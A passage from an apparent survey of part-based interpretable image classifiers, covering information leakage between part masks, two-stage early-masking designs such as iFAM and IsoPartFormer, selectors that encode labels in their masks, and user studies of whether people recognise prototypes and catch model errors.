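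*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) connects each attribute to a named part. The classifier for wing colour, for example, receives only the wing vector. That vector can still carry information about the beak, because the model pools its part vectors from DINOv3's deep features, which is late masking.

One of Ramachandram's own comparisons makes this look likely. When training used annotated body points, a part's attention peaked within one patch of the correct point 70.4% of the time. Without those annotations, it did so only 8.0% of the time, and the centre of attention was almost five patches away on average, about 15% of the image's width. Yet species accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 86.4%, and the quality of attribute predictions fell only from 75.7 to 73.3 on a scale where guessing gives 50.

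A "wing" vector taken largely from the wrong place predicts wing attributes almost as well as one taken from the wing. Correlations between parts could explain some of this, as they do in the test of part specificity, but Ramachandram didn't include an early-masked comparison, which would show how much.

### What this means for the part scores

The second premise is false for PDiscoFormer, and no evidence suggests that switching to another of the tested transformers would make it true while the masks still apply to deep features. The evidence about the original PDiscoNet is indirect because it comes from ProtoPNet, which also uses convolutional features, so the amount of leakage in PDiscoNet is unknown.

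If information leaks between parts, some of the 2.5 points credited to the head in the earlier yellow-headed blackbird example could come from the wings, and the explanation doesn't show how many.

The part maps can still be good despite leakage between parts' features. PDiscoFormer's agreement with annotated parts depends on where its maps lie, so leakage doesn't lower it. Some mixing may help the maps, because a plain black patch could come from a blackbird's wing, back or tail, and only its surroundings show which.

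The combined foreground map is still useful despite leakage. PDiscoFormer classified 85.5% of the birds correctly when given only the foreground parts, all together, so most of the evidence it needs comes from the bird. Leakage is a problem when dividing that evidence among the head, wings and tail. Even then, the part maps can serve as masks for a second network that encodes each part separately.

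## Keeping parts separate from the input onward

PDiscoFormer's part vectors pick up information from outside their parts because the model applies its masks after the backbone has mixed information across patches. One remedy is to use two networks. The first predicts the part masks from the whole photograph, because it needs the surroundings to tell similar patches apart. The second receives only the patches inside a mask, so pixels outside the mask can affect its output only by changing the mask.

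### Masking inside the attention layers

Let sᵢ be 1 if the second network may use patch i and 0 if the patch is hidden. In each self-attention layer, patch i has a score eᵢⱼ for every patch j, and a softmax turns the scores into the weights αᵢⱼ. Early masking adds one term to the scores:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(eᵢₗ + Mᵢₗ)

Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if sᵢ = 0 or sⱼ = 0, and 0 otherwise

The exponential of −∞ is 0, so a hidden patch gets a weight of exactly zero and the weights of the visible patches still sum to 1. In the earlier example, a black wing patch gave a weight of 0.1 to a yellow head patch and became (1.9, 0.1). If the mask hides the head, the wing patch gives itself a weight of 1 and becomes (2, 0), whatever colour the head is. The mask has to apply in every layer, because a single unmasked layer would mix the head's colour into the wing patch.

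This works only with a hard mask, because soft values let hidden patches contribute a little. But a hard mask blocks the gradient that the first network needs in order to learn from the second network's errors. The straight-through estimator restores it, and Aniraj and colleagues write it as follows in their metonymy paper:

H = SG(H_hard) + H_soft − SG(H_soft)

H_hard and H_soft are the layer's outputs with hard and soft masks. SG ("stop gradient") leaves a value unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. If H_hard is 2.0 and H_soft is 1.9, the output is 2.0 + 1.9 − 1.9 = 2.0, the same as H_hard. The gradient comes only from the middle term, H_soft, because training treats the other two as constants.

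### Separating the object from its background

*Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a model called iFAM. Its 2026 revision is the paper on two-stage transformers and hard masking cited in earlier sections. PDiscoFormer finds the parts, and iFAM merges them into a single mask. A second DINOv2 then computes the class from the patches inside the mask. The two networks train together.

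iFAM separates the bird from the background but not the parts from each other. The patches inside the mask attend to each other freely, so a head patch can still absorb information from the wing, and iFAM can't support a claim that the head contributed 2.5 points.

Aniraj and colleagues tested it on images with misleading backgrounds. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds from CUB pasted onto new scenes. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a classifier can do well by relying on the scenery. In MetaShift, the training photographs mostly show dogs outdoors and cats indoors, but all the test photographs are indoors. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

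| Model | Where the mask applies | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | No mask | 95.8% | 76.8% |
| PDiscoFormer, best number of parts | Deep features | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| Mask from a separate saliency tool | Deep features | 83.3% | 73.5% |
| Mask from a separate saliency tool | Input | 95.2% | 77.1% |
| iFAM, best number of parts | Input | 97.0% | 88.6% |
| True outline of the bird | Deep features | 84.0% | – |
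| True outline of the bird | Input | 97.2% | – |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence for early masking. Both models use a perfect mask, but the one that applies it to deep features misclassifies 16% of the worst group, compared with 3% for the one that applies it at the input.

iFAM reduces error by about 30% on each dataset compared with the stronger baselines in Aniraj and colleagues' table, which include the fine-tuned DINOv2 on Waterbirds. The researchers say that iFAM roughly halves the error of earlier methods, which is true of the weaker baselines they quote in the text.

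A harder test uses all 200 species. Models train on ordinary CUB photographs and then classify the same birds on artificial backgrounds. Accuracy falls from 89.1% to 76.0% for PDiscoFormer with four parts, and from 90.1% to 86.1% for iFAM. A fully fine-tuned DINOv2 without masks is the most accurate on ordinary photographs, at 91.6%, but falls to 68.4% on artificial backgrounds.

ImageNet-9 includes images of objects on backgrounds from their own class and on backgrounds from random classes. Switching to random backgrounds lowers accuracy by 6.0 points for DINOv2, 5.3 for PDiscoFormer and 2.4 for iFAM. So the background influences iFAM less than the other two models, but it still has some effect, partly because the first network sometimes includes pieces of background in the mask.

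### Removing parts at test time

If iFAM's mask includes something irrelevant, a user can remove it without retraining the model. With eight parts on MetaShift, one part mostly covered indoor furnishings, which are associated with cats in the training data. Removing that part from every image raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%. Removing any other part either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy.

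A second intervention, the distance check mentioned earlier, moves individual patches to the background if they lie too far from their part's prototype. Aniraj and colleagues set the limit so that 97% or 99% of the part's training patches fall within it. On birds with artificial backgrounds and 16 parts, the 97% limit raised accuracy from 86.2% to 87.3% and reduced the keypoint error from 8.0% to 6.2%, so the maps also fitted the birds better.

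Using both interventions on MetaShift raised worst-group accuracy by 4.2 points for iFAM but only 1.3 for PDiscoFormer, as you would expect if PDiscoFormer's remaining patches still contain information about the deleted ones. Choosing a suitable number of parts helped iFAM more than fixing a bad choice afterwards. It reached 88.6% with four parts and no interventions, compared with 83.0% after the interventions.

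The same approach gave mixed results in detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, where the hard cases were patients without a drainage tube. On these cases, PDiscoFormer scored 46.7 and iFAM scored 65.9, where guessing gives 50. Removing a part that covered the centre of the chest, where tubes often appear, added 1.4 points on the hard cases but lowered the average over all cases by 1.5 points. Removing distant patches as well brought the hard-case score to 69.0.

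### Separating the parts from each other

The two-stage model in the metonymy paper separates parts more strictly than iFAM does. Aniraj and colleagues reuse the early masking from their leakage tests, setting the attention mask to −∞ between patches of different parts so that those patches cannot attend to each other. One pass through the network therefore encodes the head, wings and tail as if they were separate images.

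This model learns from attribute labels instead of class labels. CUB has 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as "bill shape: hooked" and "wing colour: blue". Most of them mention a body part, so they give much more information than a species name, although they don't show where the part is. The benefit of isolation is best measured against a one-stage model trained on the same attributes.

| Version | CUB ARI | CUB NMI | CelebA ARI | X-ray overlap |
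|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, late masking | 50.3 | 62.0 | 49.5 | 0.58 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 42.0 | 59.7 | 69.4 | 0.28 |
| Two stages, hard masks | 71.0 | 67.3 | 80.3 | 0.56 |
| Two stages, straight-through | 73.9 | 70.9 | 97.5 | 0.76 |

The X-ray overlap is the share of findings for which the most predictive part touches the radiologist's outline.

Isolation improves the maps because the network has only the pixels inside the mask, so the mask has to grow until it covers the evidence. With late masking, a model can predict the attributes of the whole head from a few patches near the eye, since those patches already contain information about the rest. With purely hard masks, the gradient passes only through patches that are already selected, so it can train the first network to drop a patch but not to add one. The straight-through version also provides a gradient for unselected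 patches. On X-rays, it found parts in both lungs, while the other three versions often covered only the left.

Some of the improvement on X-rays may come from larger masks, since a part that expands over a whole lung will touch more outlines even if its features are no better. The rise on birds is more convincing because ARI penalises a part that spreads over several body regions. But the scoring still uses the seven merged regions, which favour a model that learns from attributes.

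Aniraj and colleagues blame leakage for the poor result with soft masks, but soft masks evidently don't always lead to heavy leakage. On the CelebA face dataset, soft and straight-through masks do equally well on their own measure of part specificity (0.167, against 0.017 for the one-stage model). In iFAM, replacing hard masks with soft ones lowered accuracy on artificial backgrounds by only 0.4 points.

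Isolating parts reduces accuracy. The table compares attribute predictions by mean average precision for birds and faces, and by area under the ROC curve for X-rays.

| Prediction from | CUB | CelebA | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage model | 34.7 | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Second stage alone | 34.2 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
| Both stages added together | 36.3 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

Keeping parts separate barely lowers performance on birds but lowers it by 8.5 points on faces. A model that can use the whole face might guess from lipstick that someone is wearing earrings, which it can't do from an isolated ear.

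Adding the first stage's scores to the second's more than recovers the loss, and Aniraj and colleagues conclude that users don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. But the first stage uses late masking, so the combined score includes the leakage that the second stage was built to prevent. On X-rays, the combination scores 88.4, while the second stage alone, which guarantees isolation, scores 81.0.

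The two-stage model is also slower, processing 143 images per second on one graphics card instead of 310.

### Reporting pairs of parts openly

Some evidence depends on two parts together, such as a dark wing on a bird with a pale head. IsoPartFormer, from Tomczyk and colleagues, therefore scores every pair of parts as well as every individual part, forming a graph with parts as nodes and pairs as edges.

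The model finds six parts in advance and runs each one through the backbone alone. It also shifts the position information so that every part appears at the centre of the grid, which hides where in the photograph the part was. The score of part k for class c is

z(c, k) = s · wₖ · (cos(fₖ, P(c, k)) − 1)

Here fₖ is the part's feature vector, P(c, k) is a learned prototype of that part for that class, wₖ is the share of the object that the part covers, and s is a learned scale. Suppose a head covers 20% of a bird, and its feature vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one species' head prototype and 0.6 with another's. Before scaling, the scores are −0.02 and −0.08, so the head adds 0.06 more to the first species' total than to the second's. A similar formula scores each of the 15 pairs of parts. The last four layers of the backbone process the patches of both parts together, and the result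 counts as evidence from the pair.

Isolating the parts lowers this model's accuracy on CUB only slightly, from 92.6% with unrestricted attention to 91.9%. An ordinary classifier with the same backbone reaches 92.1%. The drop is larger on aircraft, from 94.6% to 91.5%. The large backbone explains some of the model's lead over PDiscoFormer, but a version with a backbone of PDiscoFormer's size still reaches 90.7% on CUB.

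The version with unrestricted attention is the most useful comparison because it has the same parts and prototypes. Tomczyk and colleagues made 1,040 replacements, each swapping one part for the same part of a similar species. With unrestricted attention, the new part still favoured the original species in 86% of cases, because attention had filled it with information from the rest of the bird. With isolation, this happened in 3%. A user could predict the isolated model's new answer every time by updating the replaced part's score in the original explanation. For the unrestricted version, this worked 84% of the time.

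The pairs add 0.8 points of accuracy overall, and 2.9 points on the quarter of photographs where the parts alone are most ambiguous. They make the explanation harder to read, since a score for "head and wing" doesn't belong to either part alone. When Tomczyk and colleagues need one number per part, they give each part half the score of every pair it belongs to. The numbers still add up to the exact total, but the equal split is a convention.

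In their tests, preventing the two parts of a pair from attending to each other left accuracy on CUB unchanged at 91.8%. The useful information is apparently the combination of the two parts' appearances, which the model could calculate from the separate part vectors with much less computation. IsoPartFormer needs 3.5 times the computation of a single pass through its backbone, mostly to find the object and its parts.

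### Tying attributes to named parts

Ramachandram's concept bottleneck model keeps parts separate at a different step, when it predicts attributes. A fixed table assigns 293 attributes to 12 named body parts, and the classifier for each of these attributes receives only the vector of its own part. Another 19 attributes, which describe size and overall shape, use a vector for the whole bird. Changing the beak vector therefore can't affect the prediction for wing colour, regardless of how training turns out.

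To find part p, the model scores each patch n:

S(p, n) = qₚ · kₙ / √d + log gₙ − ‖φₙ − μₚ‖² / (2σₚ²)

The first term measures how well the patch matches the part. The second uses gₙ, a value between 0 and 1 indicating whether the patch is on the bird. The last gives more weight to patches near the part's usual position μₚ. The width σₚ starts at five patches, so the weight of a patch ten patches away is initially multiplied by e⁻², or about 0.14.

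The usual positions keep the parts from all settling on the same place, but a few annotated photographs are needed to put them on the right anatomy. Annotating about 27 photographs raised the share of attention peaks near the correct body point from 8.0% to 52.8%, compared with 70.4% when all 5,394 were annotated. With this little annotation, the model gets parts with names, which partition models lack.

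The guarantee starts only at the part vectors, which come from late masking. Taking the vectors from an isolated second stage instead would extend the guarantee back to the pixels, and the table would work just as well with them.

Information about the class can also pass through the attribute predictions. Ramachandram's species classifier was 89.0% accurate when trained together with the attributes, but 77.1% accurate when it had to use attribute predictions that were already fixed. Randomly corrupting half the attributes ruined the model with fixed predictions but hardly affected the jointly trained one. The jointly trained model had apparently stored species information in the exact attribute probabilities, beyond what the attribute names describe.

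### What a mask can give away

A mask can carry hidden information in much the same way. In a two-stage model, the first network receives the whole photograph, so it could recognise the species and produce a mask that signals the answer to the second network. The explanation would then be wrong about where the decision was made, even though every pixel outside the mask was hidden from the second network.

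Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They trained L2X, in which a selector chooses pixels and a predictor names the digit from them. The predictor was right 96.0% of the time, even though the selector could choose only one pixel per image. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, but the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position, for example by picking one spot for every 3 and another for every 7.

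They also proved that this is the best solution for a family of such methods. The optimal selector chooses at most one feature if the image fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises the number of selected features. PDiscoFormer divides each bird photograph into a grid of 37 by 37 patches, or 1,369, more than enough to give each of 200 species its own patch.

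A selector can mislead without using a code. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, which indicates heart damage, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the scan, pass only that scan to the predictor, and leave the blood test out of the explanation. Similarly, in a bird classifier, the first network could detect the sea and then include only the bill in the mask.

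*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes the general argument using text classifiers that first select a passage and then predict a label from it. If the selector is trained with access to the final task, it could determine the label first and then pick a passage to match. The paper concludes that such designs are inherently misleading, and that the selector should summarise the text without access to the task.

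One remedy is to stop the predictor from learning the code. Jethani and colleagues first train a predictor on random masks, which keep each feature with a probability of one half regardless of the image. These masks carry no information about the label, so the predictor has to learn from the visible features. They then train the selector against this predictor. Retraining a predictor on the selector's own masks would not expose the problem, because the new predictor could learn the same code. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) instead selects features step by step, without giving the selector the full set. This would be hard to apply to part maps, since drawing a bird's wing requires looking at the whole bird.

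Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge the risk for jointly trained models like iFAM, but argue that part discovery gives the masks a structure that earlier selectors lacked. The losses rule out the simplest codes. A mask that used one fixed position for each species would violate equivariance, which requires the mask to move when the photograph shifts. All species share the same few prototypes, so the first network can't draw an arbitrary pattern for each one. Part dropout also removes parts at random during training, which would garble many codes. None of this prevents subtler signals, such as a border whose position differs slightly between species.

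An ablation offers indirect support. With one part and the shaping losses, iFAM classified 89.0% of ordinary bird photographs correctly and 84.2% of those with artificial backgrounds. Without the losses, accuracy rose to 90.3% on ordinary photographs but fell to 80.2% on those with artificial backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy on MetaShift also fell, from 86.9% to 79.1%. Masks trained without the losses therefore seem to let in information that helps only when the backgrounds are familiar. This information could be a code or ordinary background inside a badly drawn mask.

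To test the masks, Tomczyk and colleagues kept the shape and layout of IsoPartFormer's parts but filled every part with the average colour. The classifier identified 0.7% of 2,000 birds correctly, compared with 0.5% expected from guessing, so it doesn't identify the species from the outlines alone. It might still use them in combination with real plumage, which a test with blank parts can't detect. Training a new classifier on only the outlines would show how much information they contain, though some of that information would be legitimate, since a long tail is a real feature of a bird.

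This result also can't be applied to iFAM or the per-part model from the metonymy paper. IsoPartFormer fixes its parts before it trains the classifier, so its part finder never learns from the classifier's mistakes. The part finders in the other two models do, and the same kind of joint training allowed L2X to develop its code.

Even without a code, the rest of the photograph can affect the answer through the first network. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in bird photographs with backgrounds from other photographs. When they kept the original parts, none of IsoPartFormer's predictions changed. When they let the model find the object and its parts again, 21.5% of the predictions changed, slightly more than the 18.5% for the version with unrestricted attention. The new backgrounds had moved the crop around the bird and altered the foreground mask. The part scores are exact for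 the parts shown to the user, but they don't cover how the model selected those parts.

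## Whether people recognise the parts and can use them

The last premise of the argument for part-based explanations is that people recognise the parts and can use them. Researchers often take agreement with annotations as evidence for this. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* describes NMI and ARI as directly reflecting how closely the parts "align with human conception". But these scores compare part maps with points or masks that annotators drew earlier, so they can be calculated without anyone looking at the learned parts.

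"Human-meaningful" can also refer to four different things, and each needs its own test.

| What "meaningful" refers to | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The part looks coherent | Show people several regions that the model assigns to one part, and ask whether they show the same thing |
| People can identify the part | Ask them to name it, or to find it in a new photograph |
| The model's idea of "similar" matches theirs | Compare the model's similarity scores with people's judgements |
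| The explanation is useful | Ask people to predict the model's answer or catch its errors, and compare them with people who saw no explanation |

A part can pass one of these tests and fail another. People might call a part that covers the beak and legs incoherent, yet find it easily in a new photograph once they have seen a few examples. They might recognise the head part and still not notice that the model has named the wrong species. For the same reason, *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models for medical images, recommends testing explanations at five levels. At one level, experts judge whether a prototype has clinical meaning, and at another, clinicians make decisions with and without the explanations.

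### Whether a part looks coherent

When Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, they reported, from their own reading of the pictures, that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. For *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) trained six part-prototype networks, and one other method of finding visual concepts, on images of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the prototypes. Participants saw two prototypes at a time, each marked on its training image, and picked whichever showed only a relevant part of the object, which could be one, both or neither.

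The participants accepted 95% of TesNet's prototypes, but only 66% of ProtoPNet's and 52% of SPARROW's. SPARROW's training includes losses added specifically to make its prototypes coherent, so such losses don't guarantee that people will find the prototypes coherent.

This experiment showed each prototype on a single image, so it couldn't test whether the prototype represents the same thing in other images. Pardyl and colleagues showed several patches per concept in their 2026 study of DisParQ. They recruited 120 native English speakers through the platform Clickworker and compared DisParQ with PIP-Net and with CFM, a model that learns overlapping concepts and names them from a list of words. They did not include PDiscoFormer.

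Each participant answered 42 questions about birds, cars and the mixed objects of PartImageNet. In half of them, they saw the patches that most strongly activated one concept and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the patches all showed the same visual feature. The researchers hid which model the concept came from. They picked each concept from the four most important for the model's prediction on a random test image.

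Overall, participants rated DisParQ's concepts as more consistent than those of the other two models. The lead over PIP-Net was clear on birds but not statistically significant on cars. On PartImageNet, all three models received similarly low ratings.

Many people took part in the survey, but they judged few concepts. Its three versions showed different concepts, for a total of 21 per model, seven from each dataset. DisParQ learns 1,024 concepts for each dataset. The significance tests compare participants, so they suggest that other people would rate these 21 concepts similarly. They provide much less evidence about the concepts that nobody rated.

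### Finding a part in a new photograph

The other 21 questions tested whether people could find a concept in a new image. Participants saw the concept's strongest patches beside an image with four lettered regions, and chose the region that matched the concept or "None of the above". The correct answer was the region where the model had located the concept. Guessing would be right 25% of the time among the four regions, or 20% among all five options.

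| Dataset | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 65.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 72.9% | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| PartImageNet | 69.3% | 53.2% | 48.6% |
| All | 69.0% | 60.1% | 51.5% |

The main text of the paper gives 53% for CFM, slightly more than the 51.5% in the detailed results.

People did much better than chance with all three models, but their ratings of how consistent the concepts looked did not closely match how often they found the right region. On birds, participants rated DisParQ's concepts as more consistent than PIP-Net's, yet matched them correctly in only four more cases out of 280. On PartImageNet, they gave DisParQ's concepts low ratings but still found the right region 69% of the time. Evidently, a set of patches can look mixed and still resemble one region of a new image more than the other three.

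The difficulty of this task depends partly on how a model divides an image, because the wrong options were also regions that the model had identified. CFM's concepts can overlap, unlike DisParQ's. Overlapping regions are probably harder to tell apart, so some of the gap between the two models may come from the layout of the regions rather than the clarity of the concepts.

Participants could also have matched colours or textures without knowing what they were looking at. Neither Pardyl and colleagues nor Davoodi and colleagues asked anyone to name a part. A person who correctly matches a patch of brown feathers may think of it as "wing", "back" or just "brown feathers", and would interpret an explanation differently in each case.

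### Letting people split a part

If people find a part inconsistent, they may be able to correct it. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) present YoursProtoP, a method that lets users split a PIP-Net prototype in two. When a prototype mixes, for example, heads and wings, the user labels each of its patches "Concept A", "Concept B" or "Something Else".

The method then copies the prototype, so both prototypes respond to the same patches at first. It freezes the rest of the network and trains only these two prototypes. If p is the original prototype's activation on a patch from group A, the loss for that patch is −log p, which falls to zero as p approaches 1. The copy has the same loss on patches from group B. PIP-Net's activations at each patch sum to 1, as in a part partition, so raising one prototype's activation lowers the other's.

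A further loss keeps both prototypes from spreading onto patches that belong elsewhere:

max(0, −log(1 − p) − 0.1)

It is zero once the activation on such a patch is below about 0.095, so training doesn't push the activation any lower. At the end, the method resets the two prototypes' classification weights and trains them for one more pass through the data.

Michalski and colleagues ran a study with 54 people, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. Each participant saw ten PIP-Net prototypes that an algorithm had picked because they looked the most mixed. Participants judged 92% of the bird prototypes inconsistent, but because of this selection, the figure doesn't describe PIP-Net as a whole. Of the prototypes that were then split, participants considered 88% more consistent than before for birds, 84% for cars and 80% for pets. The work took six to ten minutes on average and about 100 decisions.

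Those last ratings are weak evidence, because people were judging the result of their own labelling and there was no comparison with a random split. An independent measure, the prototypes' purity against annotated body points, supports the method on birds. When the algorithm chose the groups itself and split the ten prototypes, purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. In an experiment with synthetic birds, though, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

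People also don't always agree about what the parts should be. Participants in the study labelled the patches the same way 89% of the time for birds and 87% for cars, but only 50% for pets. Michalski and colleagues suspect that the pet prototypes mixed more than two concepts, so people who had to sort them into two groups did it differently. A correction that makes a prototype clearer to one person could then make it less clear to another, and nobody could tell from a single set of annotations which of them was right.

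A user might also want to separate the beak from the legs, which PDiscoFormer's four-part bird model puts into one part. Nobody seems to have tried user-guided splitting on a partition model.

### Similar to the model and similar to a person

Part-prototype networks rely on similarity more explicitly than partition models do, because their explanations have the form "this looks like that". Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, point out that people can understand such an explanation only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would find them similar. They constructed cases in which ProtoPNet scores patches as similar when they look different to a person, and others in which it scores patches as different when they look similar to a person.

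In the first experiment, they took a bird photograph in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a head prototype to the head. They then searched for pixel changes, of at most 8 on the 0 to 255 colour scale, that would lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else. The photograph looked the same to a person, but the network now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score than before. It still classified the species correctly. So the network can rate two patches as very similar when a person would see no similarity between them.

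In a second experiment, which involved no attack, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB after strongly compressing the images of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, as might happen when photographs come from two sources. The network computed high similarity between a compressed test photograph and its prototypes, but the scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed original, which looks almost identical. The network had evidently learned to use traces of the compression, but its explanation highlighted parts of the bird. A user would see a sensible match between two birds and could not tell that compression had affected the scores.

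Neither experiment involved human participants. Birds are also an easy case, because anyone can tell a stomach from a head. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where users may be unable to spot an absurd match. They also found that training on perturbed images makes ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) used ordinary photographs to measure the gap between people's and the network's judgements of similarity. They asked people to rate how similar each prototype looked to the region the network had matched with it. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, or practically no correlation. They found no significant correlation for ProtoPNet either, though a non-significant result can also come from too little data.

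Davoodi and colleagues asked participants to pick the pairs of prototype and matched region that showed conceptually similar things. They used choices instead of ratings because people use rating scales differently. They also outlined the area where the network's response exceeded 70%, instead of drawing a rectangle as ProtoPNet does. If the network responds to two separate spots in the background, a rectangle can enclose the bird between them.

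| Network | Prototypes accepted as a clear part | Matches accepted as similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

Even for the best network, people accepted fewer than half of the matches between prototypes and image regions. ProtoTree's prototypes are nearly always recognisable parts, but about two thirds of the time people don't find the matched region similar to the prototype.

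A classifier can be accurate without good matches. If a region is at distance 8 from the prototype of the right species and 9 from all the others, the model chooses the right species, although the region doesn't closely resemble any prototype. Davoodi and colleagues saw an extreme case when they gave TesNet only one prototype for each of seven kinds of cat and dog. Its accuracy was about 88%, but the similarity between prototypes and matched regions was very low.

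PDiscoNet and PDiscoFormer make the same kind of comparison when they assign patches to parts. They assign a patch to the head because it is closer to the head prototype than to any other, which may not be the reason a person would give. Changing pixels as Hoffmann and colleagues did might therefore also shift these models' part maps, but their study tested only ProtoPNet.

### Predicting the model and catching its errors

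An explanation could help someone predict what the model will answer, or notice when the answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues tested both uses in 19 studies with 50 participants each. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, Grad-CAM's saliency maps, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the image. They hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

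In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In a harder task, they saw the explanations for four candidate species and tried to pick the right species. The table shows the results on birds. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

| Explanation | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the right species from four |
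|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed correct predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones, but the difference is too small to be much use. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. With ProtoPNet's figures, predictions that convince the user are right 85% of the time, and those that don't are right 70% of the time. With Grad-CAM's figures, predictions that convince the user are right only 81% of the time.

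In the four-way task, Grad-CAM seems to do well only when the model is right. On photographs that the model had misclassified, participants picked the right species 26% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. When Kim and colleagues asked them which species the model had chosen for such photographs, they were right 54% of the time. So participants could tell something from the heat maps about what the model had decided, but almost nothing about whether the decision was correct.

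Davoodi and colleagues got far better results than Kim and colleagues. Their participants correctly predicted 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions, 93% of TesNet's and 49% of ProtoPool's. The two studies presented the explanations differently. Kim and colleagues showed only the matched regions, without ProtoPNet's scores. Davoodi and colleagues criticised this and listed the ten strongest prototypes, each with a confidence percentage and a class number.

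That may have made the task too easy. The instructions told participants to look at the class numbers, so they could add up the percentages for each number without looking at the birds. The 96% is evidence that people can follow the last step of ProtoPNet's calculation, but not that they understood the prototypes. Other participants had rejected 60% of ProtoPNet's matches as dissimilar.

Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. For ProtoPool on birds, ten prototypes were enough for only 12% of decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes were enough for 39%. A short explanation of most ProtoPool decisions would therefore leave out evidence that changed the answer.

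Neither study compared people who had explanations with people who had only the predictions. *Deep Prototype Learning* found one study of medical prototype models that tested clinicians this way. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a ProtoPNet-based model's predictions and finally with its explanations too.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment of this kind, based on the answers of 705 people. One group told fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, and another told Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Within each task, some participants worked alone and some saw the model's answer. Others also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "striped chest" or "white throat", and some could change those concepts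 and watch the answer update. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

People working alone were right on 76% of the emails. Those who saw the model's answer were right on 81%, and those who also saw the concepts were right on 83%, whether or not they could change the concepts. The differences among the three groups with AI support were not significant overall. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the answer. This is the best evidence so far that an explanation built into a model can help people catch its errors.

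The overall gain was small because the model was wrong about only a fifth of the emails. The averages imply that people with concepts were about one point less accurate than the others on emails the model got right, so the concepts made them more sceptical almost only when the model was wrong. People who could change the concepts mainly changed those the model had detected wrongly.

Bogani and colleagues conclude from the two tasks that showing people concepts can work better than showing only the model's answer when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively change them. The sparrow task fits these conditions better than the email task, in which participants had to judge concepts such as "time pressure" or "operational tone".

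The benefit may not carry over to partition models, which don't supply words such as "striped chest" that a user can check against the bird.

### Whether a tidy map raises trust without improving judgement

PDiscoNet and PDiscoFormer compute their part maps before they score any species. The map for a given photograph is therefore the same whichever species they predict, and it looks just as tidy when the prediction is wrong. If people take a neat division into head, wings and tail as a sign that the prediction is reliable, the map could increase their trust in wrong answers.

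Kim and colleagues found that participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions, and concluded that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. But no group judged predictions without explanations, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. Some of this belief may therefore just be a tendency to say yes.

Participants also said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. They wanted 6.2 points more accuracy in low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more in high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. So they were willing to give up the most accuracy where errors are most dangerous, in return for explanations that had hardly helped them detect errors. The question was hypothetical, though, and someone might reasonably want to be able to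 examine a dangerous system's reasoning after an accident.

Experiments outside image classification had similar results. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, describes a study in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging their content, and so relied on the AI too much. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants used a biased model to help them predict whether candidates would pass the bar exam, and extra material in the explanations led to unjustified support for the model.

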